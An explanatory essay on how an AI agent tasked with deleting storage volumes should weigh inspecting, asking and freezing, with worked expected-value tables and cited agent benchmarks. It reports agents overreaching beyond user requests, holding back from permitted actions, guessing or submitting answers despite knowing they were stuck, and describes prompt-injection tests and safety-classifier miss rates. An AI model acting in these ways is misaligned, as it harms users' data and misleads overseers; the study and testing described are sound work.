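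The agent can make the same mistake with C. Its search for email addresses reduced the chance of customer records from 50% to 17%. If it repeats the search and treats each result as independent, it will calculate a chance of about 4% after the second search and less than 1% after the third. But if the search missed the records because they were compressed, it will miss them every time, and the chance is still 17%. Checking the billing program's settings would give the agent more information than repeating the search a hundred times. Similarly, if the agent clears B and D with the same search, one weakness in the search could make it wrong about both.

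Errors also matter when the agent is still learning the task. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, note that mistakes in detecting events lead an agent to learn the wrong reward machine. Their method keeps a probability for each event, given the sensor readings, and favours machines that explain the more certain histories. It performed about as well as methods that started with a correct machine built by hand. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) addresses a similar problem, in which the agent knows neither the machine nor the true labelling function.

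The learning agents in this research get feedback earlier than the agent with five volumes does. Li and colleagues let their robot observe the true rewards during training, so it can learn that taking pyrite to the depot earns nothing. If the agent with five volumes misclassifies volume C, it can find out only after deleting it, perhaps months later.

### What looking can change

Some inspections change the state they inspect. If C is unmounted, the agent has to mount it before it can list its files. On Linux, even a read-only mount of a common type of filesystem may write to the disk, because the system first completes any changes that a crash interrupted. Taking a message from a queue usually removes it, so an agent could lose orders by sampling them to check whether they count as customer records. A database query can call a function that changes data. Scanning a large volume can also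 slow down everything else that uses the disk, and customers might notice.

The agent can avoid much of this disturbance by inspecting a snapshot, if the storage system can make one without writing to unmapped state. Otherwise it should choose the inspection that changes the least, and it may need the user's permission even for that.

#### Reading what it was told to protect

Opening a customer record may change nothing on C, but it copies the record into the agent's conversation. The record may then reach the company that runs the model and end up in a log. The user who said to leave customer records alone may well have wanted to prevent this too. Qu and colleagues count some sensitive reads as overreach. Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier explicit rules about where the agent may access and share secrets and confidential information.

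An agent can often learn which state holds the data it must protect without reading that data. If a database on C has a table named `invoices` with 80,000 rows and a column for customers' names, the agent doesn't need to see any of the rows. It could also run a search on the server that returns only the number of matches.

Files can also contain text that misleads the agent, including hostile text such as a hidden instruction to send data elsewhere. Claude Code screens what the agent reads for such instructions and adds a warning when it finds one. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attacks of this kind, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. But a note on C that reads "test data, safe to delete" may be an honest remark that was true three years ago, and a screen for attacks isn't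 designed to flag that.

#### Changes between the check and the action

The agent may inspect D correctly, find no customer records, and delete D an hour later, after another program has added some. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, and Rashidi treats it as a separate category in research on coding agents. Suppose other programs write customer records to D at random, once a day on average. The chance that a new record arrives between the check and the deletion is about 4% if the agent waits an hour, and about 0.07% if it waits a minute.

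A shorter gap makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the agent has to stop other programs from writing to D before it begins the check, for example by detaching the volume. It can then inspect and delete D knowing that nothing has changed in the meantime. But detaching the volume will make any program that was using D fail. If one does, the agent learns that D was in use and can reattach the volume, though the failure will have disrupted whoever was relying on the program.

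#### The git status check

Auto mode also keeps this gap short by checking a repository's status before commands such as `git reset --hard`. Its classifier receives the current `git status` just before it decides, whether or not the agent has checked it.

`git status` is useful here because it lists every tracked file in the project that differs from the last commit. If a tracked file isn't listed, it normally has no uncommitted changes. This is local closed-world knowledge about one project. The list doesn't cover files that Git ignores, and it doesn't show whether a change is three hours of work or a stray space. There is no similar command for the five volumes, because no program on the server keeps a complete list of where the customer records are.

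There is some evidence that information like this improves the classifier's decisions. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the Git repository and whether the repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic made the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the Git information contributed. The attacks were also deliberately malicious, whereas an agent that takes C for a staging volume is making an honest mistake.

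## How should an agent choose between freezing, asking and inspecting?

Inspecting usually leaves some doubt, asking takes up the user's time, and freezing leaves the disk nearly full. The agent has to weigh these drawbacks against the damage each response would prevent.

### Which Mitchell?

One design principle in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) is that a softbot should balance the effort of finding information itself against the risk of annoying the user with questions.

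In one example, a user asks the softbot to send the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU". There may be several Mitchells at the university. If the softbot asked whenever it got only a last name, some questions could be pointless, because a name like "Satyanarayanan" may well belong to only one person there. The softbot also can't assume that the one Mitchell it already knows is the only one. So it runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, a quick command that finds all the Mitchells at CMU. If there is more than one, it asks the user to choose.

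If the user leaves out "at CMU", the softbot would have to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It estimates how much effort a search would take before starting, and if it would take a lot, it first asks for details such as Mitchell's workplace or city.

This rule compares the effort of searching with the effort of asking. It leaves out the chance that the search misses somebody, and how bad it would be to send the memos to the wrong Mitchell. Etzioni and Weld covered harm with a separate rule that the softbot should refuse to make destructive changes, and they described their safety ideas as preliminary. An agent deciding whether to delete a volume needs to weigh the effort of checking against the possible harm.

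### What a check is worth

The standard approach in decision theory is to value information by how much it is expected to improve the final action. *Value of Information* (2026) traces this approach to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. A benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions, measuring the value of a hidden fact by the regret that can arise if the agent never learns it. The benchmark also includes some facts that leave the plan unchanged, to test whether agents waste questions on them.

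Suppose the agent is considering whether to delete one volume. Let

- p be the chance that the volume holds customer records,
- B the benefit of deleting it, compared with leaving it alone,
- L the loss if the deletion destroys customer records,
- d the chance that a check finds the records if they are there, and
- c the cost of the check.

Freezing has a value of 0, because B is the gain from deleting the volume compared with leaving it alone. Deleting without a check always gains B and loses L with probability p, so its expected value is B − pL.

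If the agent checks first and the check never raises a false alarm, there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There are no records, and the agent deletes the volume | 1 − p | B |
| The check finds the records, and the agent keeps the volume | pd | 0 |
| The check misses the records, and the agent deletes the volume | p(1 − d) | B − L |

Multiplying each result by its probability, adding them up and subtracting the cost of the check gives

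(1 − p)B + p(1 − d)(B − L) − c.

The following example uses the illustrative values B = 10, L = 1000 and p = 0.02. A question has a penalty of 3 because it interrupts somebody, and an inspection has a penalty of 0.5, also chosen for illustration.

| Response | d | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | | | −10 |
| Freeze | | | 0 |
| Ask a user who always answers correctly | 1 | 3 | 6.8 |
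| Inspect, and delete if nothing turns up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.32 |
| Ask an approver who catches 13.6% of dangers | 0.136 | 3 | −10.3 |

The 13.6% in the last row is the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study. Asking an approver who refuses at that rate prevents 0.02 × 0.136 × 990 ≈ 2.7 of expected loss but adds 3, so it is slightly worse than deleting the volume without asking. Freezing would be much better than either.

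In general, a check is better than deleting blindly if

pd(L − B) > c.

With these numbers, asking beats blind deletion only if the approver catches more than 15% of dangers, and it beats freezing only if the approver catches more than 66%. People in a more recent experiment did better than 13.6% but probably still fell short of 66%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People in one group first set four standing rules each, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 of 245 overreaching actions went through, 133 of them with a participant's approval, so the group blocked about 40%. A group that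 reviewed every action separately blocked about 60%. At that rate (d = 0.6), the question in the example is worth −1.1, which is better than deleting blindly but worse than leaving the volume alone.

In the table, the inspection beats the perfectly reliable question only because it subtracts less from the payoff. It misses one danger in ten, and the expected loss from those misses grows with L. The inspection is worth 9.32 − 0.002L and the question is worth 6.8 whatever L is, so the question is better once L exceeds 1260.

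#### False alarms

An inspection can also flag a harmless volume, for example because a test file contains made-up names and addresses. If this happens with probability f and the agent then keeps the volume, the check is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B + p(1 − d)(B − L) − c.

In the example, the agent loses about 0.1 for each percentage point of false alarms. Inspecting does worse than asking the reliable question when the false-alarm rate f exceeds about 5%.

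Language models can have much higher rates than that when they judge whether an action needs approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios, each with one proposed action. The models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most human annotators would have acted, and acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most would have held back. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the inspection's value would drop from 7.32 to 5.36. The agent can recover part of this loss by asking about a flagged volume, since a false alarm then adds a question instead of removing the whole benefit.

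### Inspect, ask, freeze

An agent can also combine checks. If it inspects the volume first and finds customer records, it keeps the volume and doesn't need to ask. If it finds nothing, it can ask about the doubt that remains. Compared with asking straight away, this saves a question with probability pd and always costs an inspection. If the user always answers correctly, inspecting first pays off when

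pd × (cost of a question) > cost of an inspection.

With the costs above, p has to exceed 0.185. At p = 0.5, asking straight away is worth 2, and inspecting before asking is worth 2.85. An agent that inspects and then deletes whenever it finds nothing can expect to lose 45.

Setting the values of neighbouring responses equal gives the points at which the best response changes.

| Chance that the volume holds customer records | Best response |
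|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | Delete without checking |
| 0.06% to 2.5% | Inspect, and delete if nothing turns up |
| 2.5% to 18.5% | Ask straight away |
| 18.5% to 89% | Inspect, and ask if nothing turns up |
| Above 89% | Freeze |

If nobody can answer, the agent should inspect when p is below 8.7% and freeze when p is higher. If it inspects and finds nothing, it should delete only if the remaining chance of records is below B/L, which is 1% here. A clean inspection lowers an initial 2% chance to 0.2%, so the agent can delete, but it lowers a 50% chance only to 9%, so the agent has to ask, or freeze if there is nobody to ask.

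The middle row of the table is an exception to the order of inspecting, asking and freezing, because at those odds inspecting rarely removes the need to ask. But the calculation assumes that the user is always right. Real users make mistakes, so a second check also catches some of the dangers that the first one missed. Suppose L is 10,000, p is still 2%, and the user catches 95% of dangers. Asking alone is now worth −3.2 and inspecting alone −10.7, so freezing is better than either. But inspecting and then asking is worth 5.4, because records are lost only if both checks fail.

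As with repeated searches, combining asking and inspecting works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. An agent that searches only for the current invoice format and a user who has forgotten the old format could both overlook volume C. In the worst case, where the inspection catches nothing the user would miss, doing both is worth −3.6.

Inspecting first can also help an agent ask a better question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each fact by asking for it, but they usually had to explore before they could tell it was missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of these facts when it could explore the database and only 11% when it couldn't. An agent that hasn't looked at the server may not know there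 is a volume C to ask about.

An agent that asks before inspecting can also get a useless answer. In one failure from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. If the agent had looked at the site first, it could have told the users which data existed.

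Sometimes an agent should inspect and then leave things alone. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls this *investigated non-action* and scores agents on whether they investigate and then hold back if the evidence doesn't support acting. The evidence also has to concern the thing the agent is about to change.

### Asking without waiting

So far we have assumed that the agent finishes one check before it starts the next. But a user may take hours to reply, and the agent can carry on in the meantime.

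Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this choice in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, an agent needs one missing fact, which may be in existing records. In each period it can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the fact, and it can also submit a question to a user who is available only some of the time. If a search succeeds before the user replies, the agent withdraws the question.

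Suppose the agent has asked, has no other work, and the user is away. Let q be the chance that the next search succeeds, c its cost, h the cost of the user's time in answering, w the cost of one period's delay, and a the chance that the user is available in any period. The expected wait is 1/a periods, so another search is better than waiting if

q(h + w/a) > c.

Each failed search lowers q, because it makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the records contain the fact with probability 60%, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. With h = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

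When an agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the user. In the same example, an agent with no other work should ask immediately if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because the user can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. For example, an agent that still has to tidy up volume A could ask about C first and tidy A while it waits.

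Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks in batches of four, with one scripted user per batch. The models searched and did the tasks, while a fixed policy decided when they searched or asked. The table gives the average total cost of a batch. The coordinated policy takes into account how much each question delays the others.

| User available | Cost of one search | Always ask | Search once, then ask | Coordinated policy |
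|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 12.6 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 40.3 |

Searching once and then asking did badly when the user was always available, because the agents finished their other work before searching, which delayed the question. Inspecting before asking therefore works well only if the inspection is quick. Each setting had only ten batches, and when the user was rarely available, the results varied a lot depending on when the user happened to be available.

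One user may also supervise several agents, so the downside of asking a question includes delaying the answers to other agents' questions. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. Adding a third question reverses that order, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer itself, while the agent with the third question can't.

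A question can also save the user time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The formula treats c purely as a loss, so it can undervalue a question that catches a mistake before the agent builds on it.

### What agents choose in practice

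Several benchmarks let agents choose between asking the user and investigating for themselves. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ambiguous requests about databases and a limited budget for each task. In a version of the prompt in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), looking up one column's meaning uses 0.5 units of the budget, reading the database's structure uses 1, asking the user uses 2, and submitting an answer for testing uses 3.

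The two most expensive actions, asking and submitting, made up 61% of everything the models did. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models preferred trial and error to systematic exploration, and suspect that this preference comes from training. The published share combines questions and submissions, so readers can't tell how often the models asked instead of guessing.

Spending more didn't reliably help. GPT-5 completed both parts of 17.0% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.24 per task, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 9.2% at $0.60. These models are old. Trial and error is also reasonable when a wrong query only uses up some budget, unlike a wrong deletion.

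The agents in Trinh and colleagues' study could also investigate with tools and ask questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 86% to 5%. GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

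In *EA-Bench*, Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026) counted the tool calls that nine models made during office work and the facts they requested from the user. On the easier tasks, missing, redundant or conflicting information raised the number of tool calls by 14% to 72%, depending on the model. The average number of facts requested rose from about 0 to 1.4. In failed attempts, every model requested fewer facts than the task required. The models therefore asked more when information was imperfect, but often didn't ask for everything they needed.

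In 22.7% of the successful runs with imperfect information, the agent had guessed or hadn't read everything its answer depended on. A test that checks only the result would count such a run as a success, just as deleting B blindly looks like a good decision because B held no records.

More recent models still differ widely in how often they ask. On the information-finding tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. An agent that rereads the conversation before asking would avoid many of these interruptions with almost no extra work.

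Agents may also fail to ask for answers they are able to use. *InteractComp* (2025) gave search agents ambiguous questions, and their results improved dramatically when the benchmark forced them to interact with the user. Over 15 months, models' search performance improved sevenfold while their use of interaction stagnated.

Pochampally found that every model tested asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action in the same scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Even so, an agent that gives a sensible answer about when it would ask may not follow that answer when it carries out a task.

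Written rules could help. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies on when to act and when to ask, the models applied them with 97% to 100% accuracy. A developer could therefore work out the thresholds in advance and write a rule such as "inspect every volume you didn't create, and ask before deleting one unless the inspection covered everything on it". But the policies in that test left little to interpret, whereas an agent following this rule can still be wrong about whether its inspection covered everything.

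### What if nobody knows p or L?

One objection is that the agent cannot know that p is 2%, because nobody has counted how often volumes labelled "staging" turn out to hold customer records. The loss is just as hard to estimate, since the agent may not know what the records are worth to the company.

Research on this kind of choice often gives the agent the probabilities. In one task from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a prize is in one of several boxes and the agent is told how likely each box is. It can commit to a box immediately or open boxes first, which shrinks the prize. With two boxes, if opening one shrinks the prize by 10%, the agent should commit immediately only if it is more than 90% sure of one box. An agent dealing with a volume has to estimate the probabilities itself, and a wrong choice can do much more harm than missing out on a prize.

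The estimate doesn't have to be precise, however. In the example, inspecting is the best response whenever p is between 0.06% and 2.5%, so an agent that thinks p is 0.5% can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still choose correctly. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with wrong probabilities and found that on average it performed within 0.74% of the best possible, although it was up to 10% worse in individual cases. But their agents never act on a guess, so a bad estimate only wastes time and effort, whereas an agent that underestimates p before a deletion can lose the records.

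The most dangerous mistake is to estimate p so low that no check seems worthwhile. An agent that trusts the "staging" label might put p at one in a million and, following the formula, delete C immediately. A developer can guard against this by requiring an inspection before every permanent deletion, whatever the agent's estimate. This rule wastes 0.5 when the volume is harmless and there are no false alarms, but when the volume holds records, the inspection prevents a loss of 1000 nine times out of ten.

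#### Planning for the worst case

Another reply is to do without p and compare how each response turns out if the volume holds records and if it doesn't. The agent again measures each response's regret against the best response in the same situation.

| Response | Value if there are no records | Value if there are records | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 10 | −990 | 990 |
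| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspect, and delete if nothing turns up | 9.5 | −99.5 | 99.5 |
| Ask a reliable user | 7 | −3 | 3 |

An agent that wants its worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be will freeze. An agent that minimises its largest regret, the criterion Zhang and colleagues used to select questions, will ask. It only needs to know that L is more than 35, because asking then has the smallest maximum regret.

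This caution makes the agent ignore good evidence about p. At p = 2%, asking is worth 0.52 less than inspecting, a small loss for the added safety. But the agent would also ask if p were one in a million, when deleting is worth almost 10 and asking almost 7. If it faced a hundred such decisions a day, the user would have to answer a hundred nearly pointless questions, and would probably start approving them without reading. Freezing loses even more, since it gives up the whole benefit every time.

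The result also depends on the user being reliable. If the agent allows that the user might approve everything, the worst outcome of asking is −993, and freezing has the smallest regret. So an agent that plans for the worst about both the volume and the user will freeze.

L is finite in practice, because anyone who lets the agent delete something accepts some risk. The user may still object to putting a finite value on the records, and "Leave the customer records alone" sounds like an absolute rule, which would make L infinite. But an infinite L would rule out any deletion that had even a small chance of being a mistake. The agent couldn't even delete volume A, since a backup program might have written records to it. Still, the agent shouldn't decide for itself that L is small. It can use a high default unless the user sets a lower one, or reduce the loss by making a copy it can restore.
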